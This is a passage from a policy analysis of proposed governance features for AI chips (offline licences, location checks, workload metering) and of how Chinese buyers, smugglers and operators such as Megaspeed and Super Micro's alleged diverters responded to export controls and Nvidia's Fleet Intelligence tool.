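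A malfunctioning offline licence would cost a buyer much more than a malfunctioning location check. Large training runs use thousands of chips in step, so one stopped chip can hold up the others. If a cluster had 10,000 chips that each renewed their licence weekly, and one renewal in 100,000 failed, it would have about five failures a year. If the chip had a spare licence loaded, the failure might go unnoticed, but otherwise the whole run might have to wait. Under Petrie's design, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence whenever it loses power, so an operator with an unreliable electricity supply would need more spares.

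Protection against cheating can make malfunctions worse for honest owners. Petrie suggests that a chip could compare several usage meters and discard its remaining allowance if their readings disagreed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that lock themselves if somebody tampers with them. A faulty meter or tamper sensor could therefore stop an honest buyer's chip.

Petrie expects approved owners to find licensing fairly unobtrusive, and probably preferable to giving regulators remote access. He is probably right about the paperwork, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) notes that some commercial hardware already needs a licence to operate. But a foreign ministry with American chips would have to worry about a dispute with the United States, rather than with a supplier as companies that agree to such licences usually do.

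Offline licensing would hurt smugglers' customers most, because a licensed chip stops working when its last licence runs out, while a chip that fails a location check keeps working. Petrie acknowledges that the firmware version of licensing would be vulnerable to physical attacks, but he expects these to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

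In 2027, Bill Foster plans to propose operating licences that would let the government control chips as well as locate them. Accounts of the plan differ. According to Infobae, a chip that never went online might escape the rule, but Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* says that a chip could not run without an active licence. The start-up lock that Foster first described to Reuters would not affect a running chip until it restarted, whereas Petrie's meter can stop a chip at any time.

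Tom's Hardware considers a start-up lock significantly harder than finding a chip's location. Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that chipmakers could install it on new and existing chips within a year. He estimated two to four years for a more secure hardware version. The shorter estimate depends on chips already having certain security features. He inferred from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 has the essential features, but he didn't know how much secure memory was free.

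Foster's plan could make buyers more averse to location checks even before Congress votes on licensing. Location checks and licences both rely on a chip's unique identity and on firmware that only the maker can sign, so a buyer may see the location check as a first step towards licensing. Suppose a location check costs a buyer 1% of the chip's price and a licence would cost 15%. If the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the government will later require licences on the same chips, the expected cost of accepting the location check rises to 4%. The bill's wording on kill switches might make that seem less likely to buyers, but a later Congress could still pass a different law.

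### Workload metering

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to check whether anyone had used a large number of chips for a forbidden training run. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory (weights are the numbers a model learns during training). The chip would use attestation, a cryptographic proof of its identity and software, to show that the owner hadn't replaced this firmware. Inspectors would receive a hash of each snapshot, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it.

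A snapshot doesn't show by itself whether a training run was allowed, so the developer would also keep a transcript of each run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. The inspector and the developer would then check together that the training described in the transcript would have produced the snapshot. If the developer had no matching transcript, the inspector would have reason to suspect a hidden run. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could keep a second, undeclared set.

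Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 5% of an owner's chips and left a snapshot on each of those, a sample of 90 chips would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the run used only 1%, inspectors would need to sample about 460 chips for the same chance.

Metering could reveal much more about a buyer's work than a location check or a licence. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors could learn how much computation a run had used, whether the data included certain material such as code for cyberattacks, and how well the model did on tests. Shavit aims to keep the model, data and settings confidential, but leaves several technical problems unsolved. Even a summary of the run could help a competitor if it leaked.

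A simpler meter, such as the clock-cycle counter already in Petrie's licensing design, would be less intrusive. That counter measures how long a chip has run but not what it computed, so a regulator couldn't use it to tell a training run from a busy chatbot service.

Neither kind of meter can stop a chip unless it is combined with a licence, so the regulator would use the records to impose penalties afterwards. A malfunction wouldn't interrupt the work, but it could leave an honest developer unable to prove that a training run was legal. If the records of a run from three months ago are missing or damaged, the developer may have no way to replace them, whereas an inspector can settle a false location alarm by visiting the data centre and finding the chips.

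The companies that train the largest models would mind metering most, because they have the most valuable secrets and Shavit's scheme targets their work. The scheme leaves out consumer devices and can't reliably detect small training runs, so a bank that adapts a small model to its own documents would have much less to fear. Among buyers who want to evade the rules, metering would matter most to a developer hiding a large run, who might try to collect enough ungoverned chips instead. Shavit acknowledges that chips without the necessary security features limit how small a run inspectors can reliably detect.

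The full scheme is still a long way from use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses unsolved research and development problems in verifying AI work. Avellar and Grunewald list ten checks that they think governments could introduce within about a year, and on-chip metering isn't among them. The closest is an audit of how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied each customer, which needs no new feature on the chip.

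### Which feature buyers would mind most

| | Location check | Offline licence | Workload metering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What an outsider learns | Rough location, and possibly large clusters or moves | Chip identities, rough usage and what the owner declares | Amount of computation and, in Shavit's scheme, facts about training |
| Power over the chip | None, unless combined with region locking | Can stop it by not renewing the licence | None, unless combined with a licence |
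| Cost of a malfunction | Questions or an inspection | Lost computing time | Difficulty proving that past work was legal |
| Lawful buyers who mind most | Secret or air-gapped sites | Foreign governments and operators of essential services | Developers of the largest models |
| Evasion-minded buyers who mind most | Front companies and smugglers | Users of smuggled chips | Developers hiding large training runs |

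For most lawful buyers, an offline licence would probably be the most burdensome feature, followed by metering and then a location check. A bank that is open about where its data centres are loses little by confirming it. Metering would require more records and reveal more about the bank's work. But only a licence could shut down its payment systems, and even a small chance of that could outweigh the other burdens. No survey of chip buyers has tested this ranking, and a very long licence or very detailed metering could change it.

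Buyers who want to evade the rules would object to different features depending on what they want to hide. A company in China that uses smuggled chips would mind a licence most, because its chips would stop working. The front company that imported them might worry more about a location check, since it had promised to keep the chips in Malaysia. A developer hiding a training run in a permitted country would mind a workload meter most.

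Offline licences would do more than location checks or workload metering to make smuggled chips useless, but they would also give a larger number of lawful buyers a reason to choose other chips. Refusing a licence would therefore be weaker evidence of evasion than refusing a location check.

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models could object more to workload metering than to offline licences. A company that trusted the regulator to renew its licences on time might worry less about a shutdown than about inspectors learning how it trained its models.

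The operator of an air-gapped site could object more to a location check than to an offline licence. An intelligence agency may isolate its computers from all outside networks, and a location check by ping would require it to open a connection. It might be able to have on-site inspections instead, but it would have to let inspectors in. A licence could be emailed to another computer and carried in by the agency's own staff, though a licensing failure could wrongly shut the chip down. Suppose the agency values the lost isolation at 20% of the chip's price, and a wrongful shutdown would cost it ten times that price. If nothing else matters to it, it will prefer the licence as long as the chance of a wrongful shutdown over the chip's life is below 2%. If the machines ran an air-defence system and a shutdown would cost a hundred times the chip's price, the chance would have to be below 0.2%.

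## Chinese buyers and Nvidia's H20 and H200

The Chinese market offers some evidence of how real buyers behave. In July 2025 the Chinese government accused Nvidia of selling chips that outsiders could track and shut down. Chinese companies then bought far fewer Nvidia chips than the US government would allow. The buyers may have been avoiding a governance feature, but nobody has shown that the feature existed, and their own government was discouraging them from buying the chips.

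### The summons over the H20

The H20 is a slowed-down data-centre chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States banned sales of its faster chips there. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales, and in July it promised to let them resume.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20. According to its statement, which TRT World (2025) quotes, it did so because US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The regulator did not name the experts or describe a test of any chip.

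Lawmakers had indeed proposed the Chip Security Act, but it was only a bill, and it covered location checks, not shutdowns. The claim about existing technology may have been based on what the chips could do rather than what they were doing. Petrie noted that Nvidia's chips already hold the key for a location check, but having the key doesn't mean that they report their location.

Thubron reports in *China urges domestic tech companies to avoid Nvidia H20 chips* that Nvidia publicly assured customers that its products had no back doors, kill switches or spyware. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the H20 in China in return for export licences. Within days, China's industry ministry was asking Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and other companies why they had chosen the H20 over Chinese chips. Officials concentrated on companies that used the chip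 for government or security work. One data-centre operator told the Financial Times that buying the H20 wasn't banned but had become "a politically incorrect thing to do".

Some of the main buyers then planned smaller orders. Thubron attributes this to the officials' questions, which is a different reason from fear of the chip.

### Licences for the H200

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much faster chip than the H20. Until then the Commerce Department had presumed that it would refuse such applications. Its new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), introduced case-by-case review in January for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

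- It must describe how the customer secures its data centre and screens the people who use the chips remotely.
- It must list any remote users who are in China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose companies have headquarters there.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the application says.
- The computing power it sends to China and Macau must be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same type of chip.

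None of these conditions adds a governance feature to the chip, and the laboratory checks the chip's performance, not whether it contains a tracker. But a list of remote users gives the US government some of the information it might want from workload metering, so a Chinese company could object to the disclosure even if it trusted the chip.

The customer checks depend heavily on what buyers report about themselves. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that the registered address of New Matrix, a Beijing company that Commerce had cleared to assemble H200s into servers, was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company's owners have ties to a private equity fund on a US trade blacklist. A second approved assembler, Maginfra, also seemed to have a deserted office. These findings suggest that a risky buyer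 may have no reason to avoid a check that is easy to pass, though they don't prove that either company misused any chips.

### How many chips arrived

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) puts the exact number at 879,868, or about 26% of the request, for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three companies that the Pentagon considers to have military backing.

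Few of these chips reached China. In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). About ten Chinese companies had licences by mid-May, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that nothing had shipped. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that "very few" had gone to China, the South China Morning Post reported. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* links deliveries in August to a loosening of China's import block.

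By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter mainland China, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If "several" means five to ten companies, they received 50,000 to 100,000 chips, or about 6% to 11% of the number Commerce had approved for Nvidia and AMD together.

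Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. That figure covers its whole Hopper generation, not only the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* (2026). If all of that money had paid for the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000. Chinese companies were paying nearly three times as much for a much weaker Nvidia card, so most of the stockpile can't have been part of that quarter's sales.

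On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and Nvidia hasn't said whether the halt is permanent. The announcement came a day after Commerce issued new limits on chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and a week after Jensen Huang lost his job as chief executive. Because Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, the lack of licensed sales after that date is not evidence of what Chinese companies want.

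### What Huawei could offer

A Chinese company's willingness to give up an Nvidia chip depends on the alternative, which is usually Huawei's Ascend series. The H20 outperformed most chips that Chinese manufacturers could produce in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (July 2025), even though Nvidia's H100 was 3.3 to 6.69 times faster than the H20.

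The H20's clearest advantage was its memory. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that the chip beat anything Huawei could make, particularly in high-bandwidth memory. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. Moolenaar was trying to stop the sales, so he had a reason to emphasise the chip's strengths. His claim is most convincing for memory, because Nvidia had cut the H20's processing speed to meet the export limits.

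Chinese companies also preferred Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. A company that has written its software for CUDA has to adapt and retest it before it can use Huawei's chips. Even then, the company might not get enough of them. Tom's Hardware expected Huawei's manufacturer to make only about 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025.

Huawei has since increased its output, but some of its earlier progress depended on foreign factories. The House Select Committee on China reports that Huawei used a front company to obtain millions of Ascend dies (the bare silicon at the centre of a chip) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025, Moolenaar expected Huawei's next chip to be a step backwards because it would rely solely on Chinese factories, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

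Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Chinese companies can't legally buy those chips, and the Nvidia chips they can buy have a smaller lead over Huawei's.

Grey-market prices also suggest that Chinese buyers would find it hard to switch away from Nvidia. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. This is an asking price from a single source, but sellers would struggle to triple their prices if buyers saw Huawei's chips as a close substitute.

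### Four explanations for weak sales

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The orders may exaggerate demand, because Nvidia had told partners to expect as little as 5% to 10% of what they requested, and buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. The RTX PRO 5500 is also a workstation card, so it might fall outside the Chip Security Act. Even so, companies that seriously feared hidden tracking or shutdown functions would be unlikely to order millions of other Nvidia chips.

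People who buy H200s through unofficial channels should be even more afraid of tracking, because they have more to hide. A tracker built into an H200 would still be there after smugglers brought the chip into China. Yet the price these buyers pay for H200 servers has risen steeply.

The licences Mathur describes for AMD chips, including 75,000 chips for the ride-hailing company DiDi, were marked "not shipped", just like Nvidia's. This is some evidence that fear of Nvidia's chips didn't send buyers to AMD, even though the Chinese regulator hadn't summoned AMD. It is weaker evidence than the RTX orders, because the American tracking proposals would apply to AMD too, and the records cover applications only up to May.

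Official pressure explains the sales much better. If official pressure was decisive, purchases should fall when officials discourage them and rise when officials relent, whatever the companies want. H20 buyers planned smaller orders after the ministry questioned them, and H200s started to arrive when officials loosened the import block. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But this doesn't explain why the officials wanted fewer Nvidia chips.

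Chinese officials may have wanted to support Chinese chipmakers. If so, we would expect them to restrict imports most where Chinese chips are good enough, and to allow imports where they aren't. In December 2025 officials were considering whether to make H200 buyers show that they were also investing in Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. CNA, citing The Information, reports that by July 2026 officials were prepared to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference (running a finished model), they wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips.

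This pattern fits industrial policy well, but it could also come from fear that the chips could be shut down. Disabling chips used for inference would take existing services offline, while disabling chips in a training run would delay a new model. In 2025 officials had also asked most insistently about government and security work, which fits a worry about back doors. They probably had both motives, and the import limits don't show which mattered more.

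The quality of the chips explains very little of China's official resistance to them. If quality were the main problem, the much faster H200 should have sold much better than the H20. Chinese state media called the H20 outdated, but it had sold very well in China before the United States restricted it, and the H200 then met the same official resistance. Chinese companies later rushed to order the RTX PRO 5500, which is weaker than the H200.

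The sales figures are therefore a poor guide to how much buyers dislike a feature. In the earlier model, a buyer leaves when its aversion cost, *a*, is greater than its cost of leaving, *g*. Let *p* be the cost to the buyer of annoying its own government, also as a share of the chip's price. The buyer now leaves when

*a + p > g*

Suppose that leaving Nvidia would cost a Chinese company 50% of the chip's price, while staying would cost it 5% because of possible tracking and another 50% because of official disapproval. The company would leave, since staying costs more. A researcher who ignored the official pressure would conclude that the company's aversion cost was above 50%, more than ten times its real value.

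If fear did affect sales, it was fear of a feature that lawmakers had proposed and that Nvidia said its chips didn't have. Buyers might worry less about a real location check if their engineers could examine it and see what it sent out, or more if it worked well and they had something to hide.

### Whether a mandate would help Huawei

Opponents of mandatory governance features argue that customers would turn to Huawei. The summons gives this argument some support, because the Chinese regulator cited American tracking proposals when it questioned the safety of the H20. A law could give Chinese officials a better public reason to discourage purchases than a bill that hadn't passed.

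Other versions of the argument are about selling chips to China in general. Huang said in April that it would be "a disservice to our country" for the American technology industry to concede the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling advanced chips to China discouraged Huawei and others from trying harder to catch up. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports that Matt Pottinger, an official in the first Trump administration, called this idea a "fantasy". Neither side was discussing governance features. Huang's and Sacks's arguments count against a mandate for such features only if American companies would lose sales because of it.

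There are good reasons to doubt that governance features would drive away many Chinese buyers. The Chinese government already pursues self-reliance in technology and restricts foreign companies' access as Chinese companies improve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that China is using the relief from limited imports to gain time for a fuller move to its own chips. The H200 fits this view, because the American licensing rule required no tracking feature and Chinese officials still kept most of the chips out. They may still have had security concerns about the H200, since the US government routes the chips through the United States to collect a 25% tariff, and Chinese officials might suspect that someone could tamper with them there.

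A mandate could still speed up the move to Huawei if it made Chinese officials refuse chips they would otherwise have let in for training. But if officials would have accepted 200,000 H200s, American companies could lose at most those 200,000 sales because of a tracking feature, not the 3.4 million they had asked to make. While Nvidia's halt lasts, the company would lose no licensed sales in China by adding such a feature to the H200.

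## Smuggled chips, Megaspeed and Nvidia's location tool

Chinese officials' disapproval makes it hard to tell what legal buyers in China think of Nvidia's chips. Smuggling is more direct evidence of demand from buyers who want to avoid detection, because anyone who diverts a banned chip has to hide where it went. But most of this evidence comes from before Nvidia introduced its location tool in December 2025, when smugglers had no tracked chips to avoid.

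### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most thorough estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. It doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

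Epoch AI reached this number by blending two estimates. The first starts with chips that left legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, were missing or on their way to China. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for unnoticed smuggling. Its middle guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that a quarter of smuggling gets noticed. This first estimate came to about 530,000 H100s.

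For the second estimate, Epoch AI put the number of dealers inside China at 38 to 150 in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per year. It multiplied these figures, added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got about 700,000 H100s.

The two results are close, but both depend heavily on journalists' reports and probably include some of the same chips. The total depends most on the detection rate. If all the alleged diversions were real, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 350,000 H100s, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million.

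Other estimates fall within Epoch AI's range, but they aren't fully independent of it. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure to reach its own total of 452,000 H100s.

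Customs records are a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, at $35,000 to $50,000 per chip, it would amount to about 64,000 to 91,000 chips on this one route. But the records don't show what was inside the servers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips explicitly named in documents and found just $13.4 million worth moving through the region. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

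Epoch AI's middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, close to the 2% share that evasion-minded buyers had in the invented market. The shares are similar only in size, because many people who use smuggled chips may not be doing anything dangerous. One broker's $120 million order was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Selling banned chips isn't illegal inside China, and dealers advertise them openly on social media, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

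### What grey-market prices measure

Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for its main AI chips, so any premium can only be measured against an estimate of the ordinary price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts publicly listed H100 servers at about $35,000 per GPU and suggests an H200 would cost about $4,000 more than an H100. The first two rows below use the ordinary prices in Epoch AI's smuggling database for 2024 and 2025, and the last two use these server prices. The final row gives the asking price that CNA reported for late October 2026.

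| Sale or offer | Ordinary price | Grey-market price | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2,000 chips | $50 million | $103 million | 2.1 |
| 4,800 chips | $180 million | $230 million | 1.3 |
| 2,400 chips for the appliance maker | About $84 million | $120 million | 1.4 |
| Server with eight H200s | About $310,000 | About $900,000 | 2.9 |

Epoch AI says more generally that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The much higher ratio in October 2026 comes from a single source and may not be typical. American restrictions alone can't explain it, because the United States was licensing H200 sales to China by then. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong in November were licensed exports, so an estimate of smuggling shouldn't include them. Keeping them out of the mainland probably helped push up the price there.

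The premium shows how much extra a buyer in China will pay for a chip that is hard to get. It has to cover the smugglers' front companies, false papers and risk of prison, and scarcity lets dealers add a profit. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, so a buyer might pay even more for a banned chip that came with support.

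None of this evidence shows how much buyers would pay to avoid a governance feature. In 2024 and 2025, neither a smuggled H100 nor one sold legally in Malaysia had an active location check, so the difference between their prices can't include a premium for avoiding one.

To isolate that payment, a researcher would need prices for chips with and without the feature that were the same model, had the same legal status, and were sold in the same place at the same time. Suppose dealers in Shenzhen sold smuggled H200s for $110,000 without a location check and $105,000 with one. Avoiding the check would be worth about $5,000, even though both chips cost almost three times the ordinary price.

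Even this comparison could understate how much some buyers dislike the check. If a technician could disable the check for $500, nobody would pay much more than $500 extra for a chip without one. A location check also threatens the front company in Malaysia more than the final buyer, so Shenzhen may be the wrong market to study. It might be better to compare what Malaysian companies pay for second-hand servers with and without tracking, before and after Nvidia began to require its tool.

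### The Super Micro prosecution

On 19 March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people over the alleged diversion of servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. They are presumed innocent. Fortune (2026) reports that Super Micro said the indictment named neither the company nor its chief executive.

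The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, identified as Company-1, ordered the servers and signed false papers saying it would use them itself, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that most of them went to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI allows for a total of between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth sent to China.

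Super Micro's compliance staff checked where the servers were. According to the indictment, the defendants prepared for these inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

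If the allegations are true, Company-1 could buy from a supplier that carried out audits and then fake the results, so it didn't need to look for chips that nobody would check. The model of buyer sorting allows for this, since a buyer who expects to fool a check has little reason to avoid it. Until the fraud came to light, sales records would have shown $2.5 billion of servers under supervision in Southeast Asia.

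A timed location check would be much harder to fool with dummies, because a dummy has no chip to sign the reply. But Company-1 could have claimed that the real servers were still in storage, waiting for space in a data centre. A regulator would need to set a deadline for each chip's first reply, or the owner could use this excuse for months.

### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence runs as a small program on the customer's servers. It collects telemetry (data about a chip's location, health or use), including power draw, temperature, memory errors and how busy each GPU is, according to Converge Digest. It estimates a chip's location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

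The program's code is public, so an operator can check what it collects. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it cannot disable a chip. The program works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Only the newer two can prove their identity and software by attestation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool's evidence about Hopper chips, which smugglers still trade, is therefore weaker.

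Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, but installing it was optional for operators, so Jacobs thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer who did install it.

By 30 November the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million GPUs (4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell) that Huang said Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia has shipped another year's worth of chips since then, so the share today is probably 1% or less. Excluding retired chips would raise it slightly, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that such totals include chips no longer in use.

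This small share doesn't mean that 99% of owners refused to be tracked. The tool had been generally available for only six months, and operators could already monitor their own chips with another Nvidia program that keeps the data on site. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies, which are not the main suspects in smuggling, owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The share of chips that the tool covers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would be a more useful figure.

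In early November 2026 Nvidia started to reward operators for using its location tool. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. This gives honest operators more reason to enrol. But preferred access would also attract smugglers, who could install the tool on the servers that stay in Malaysia and leave it off those bound for China. Nvidia could catch this by comparing the serial numbers of enrolled chips with its sales records, if it knew which company had finally received each server.

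On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes the requirement as covering non-American neoclouds in general, while CBS News says it applies to "some" of them. Operators will use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also plans to visit sites after delivery. It announced no timetable or penalties, so it is too early to know who will refuse.

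The focus on neoclouds fits the largest known cases. Company-1 and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud provider, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100s in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, or nearly 90%. But journalists and prosecutors may find large cases more easily. The list also includes a college student and a company called Janford Realtor, and C4ADS traced purchases through research projects and shell companies. A smuggler might avoid the new requirement by setting up a front company that doesn't claim to be a cloud provider.

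### Megaspeed and the blocked inspections

Megaspeed began in 2023 and became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. By November 2025, it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The suspicion that Megaspeed sent chips to China is based on Bloomberg's reporting on the gap of 50,000, but Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that it sent none.

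Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, explained why at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. He testified that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect the chips there, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He said servers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was unwilling to let it check every box. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies that Nvidia won't sell to.

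CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* gives a slightly different version, in which some Megaspeed employees didn't want Nvidia's staff to examine the company's systems during a data centre visit. Both versions come from Huang's testimony, and there are reasons to be careful with it. A few weeks earlier he had said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, which is hard to reconcile with blocked inspections. He also had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive that he hadn't reported to Nvidia's board, and Nvidia has an interest in appearing to have acted firmly.

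Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export rules. The Justice Department is leading a criminal inquiry and has sent Nvidia subpoenas over possible chip smuggling, but doesn't regard the company as a target, according to an unnamed source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

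As in the invented market, Megaspeed's refusal is weaker evidence of diversion if honest companies often refuse too. A cloud provider might keep a supplier's staff away from its machines to protect its tenants' secrets, or object to opening sealed boxes. Suppose that one in five operators with Megaspeed's record of imports were diverting chips, and that 80% of those would obstruct an inspection. If 20% of the honest operators would also obstruct it, a refusal would raise the chance of diversion from 20% to 50%. If only 5% would, the chance would rise to 80%. Nobody has published how often honest data centres turn away Nvidia's inspectors.

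The episode is also weak evidence of how buyers would respond to a feature on the chip. Megaspeed allegedly obstructed a physical inspection six months before Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, so it had no tracking tool to refuse. A company that lets nobody open its boxes might still agree to a location check, which would reveal much less about its customers. It might also prefer the check because it would miss some chips. The tool runs only on servers that someone has installed and switched on, so it would have produced no data on the chips in Megaspeed's unopened boxes, or on any that had already left.

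Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because it refused. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, which bars it from buying sensitive American technology without a licence, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's ban. Commerce had been investigating since 2024 and had asked Nvidia for sales records, visited a site and interviewed people, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other agencies had wanted the listing for months.

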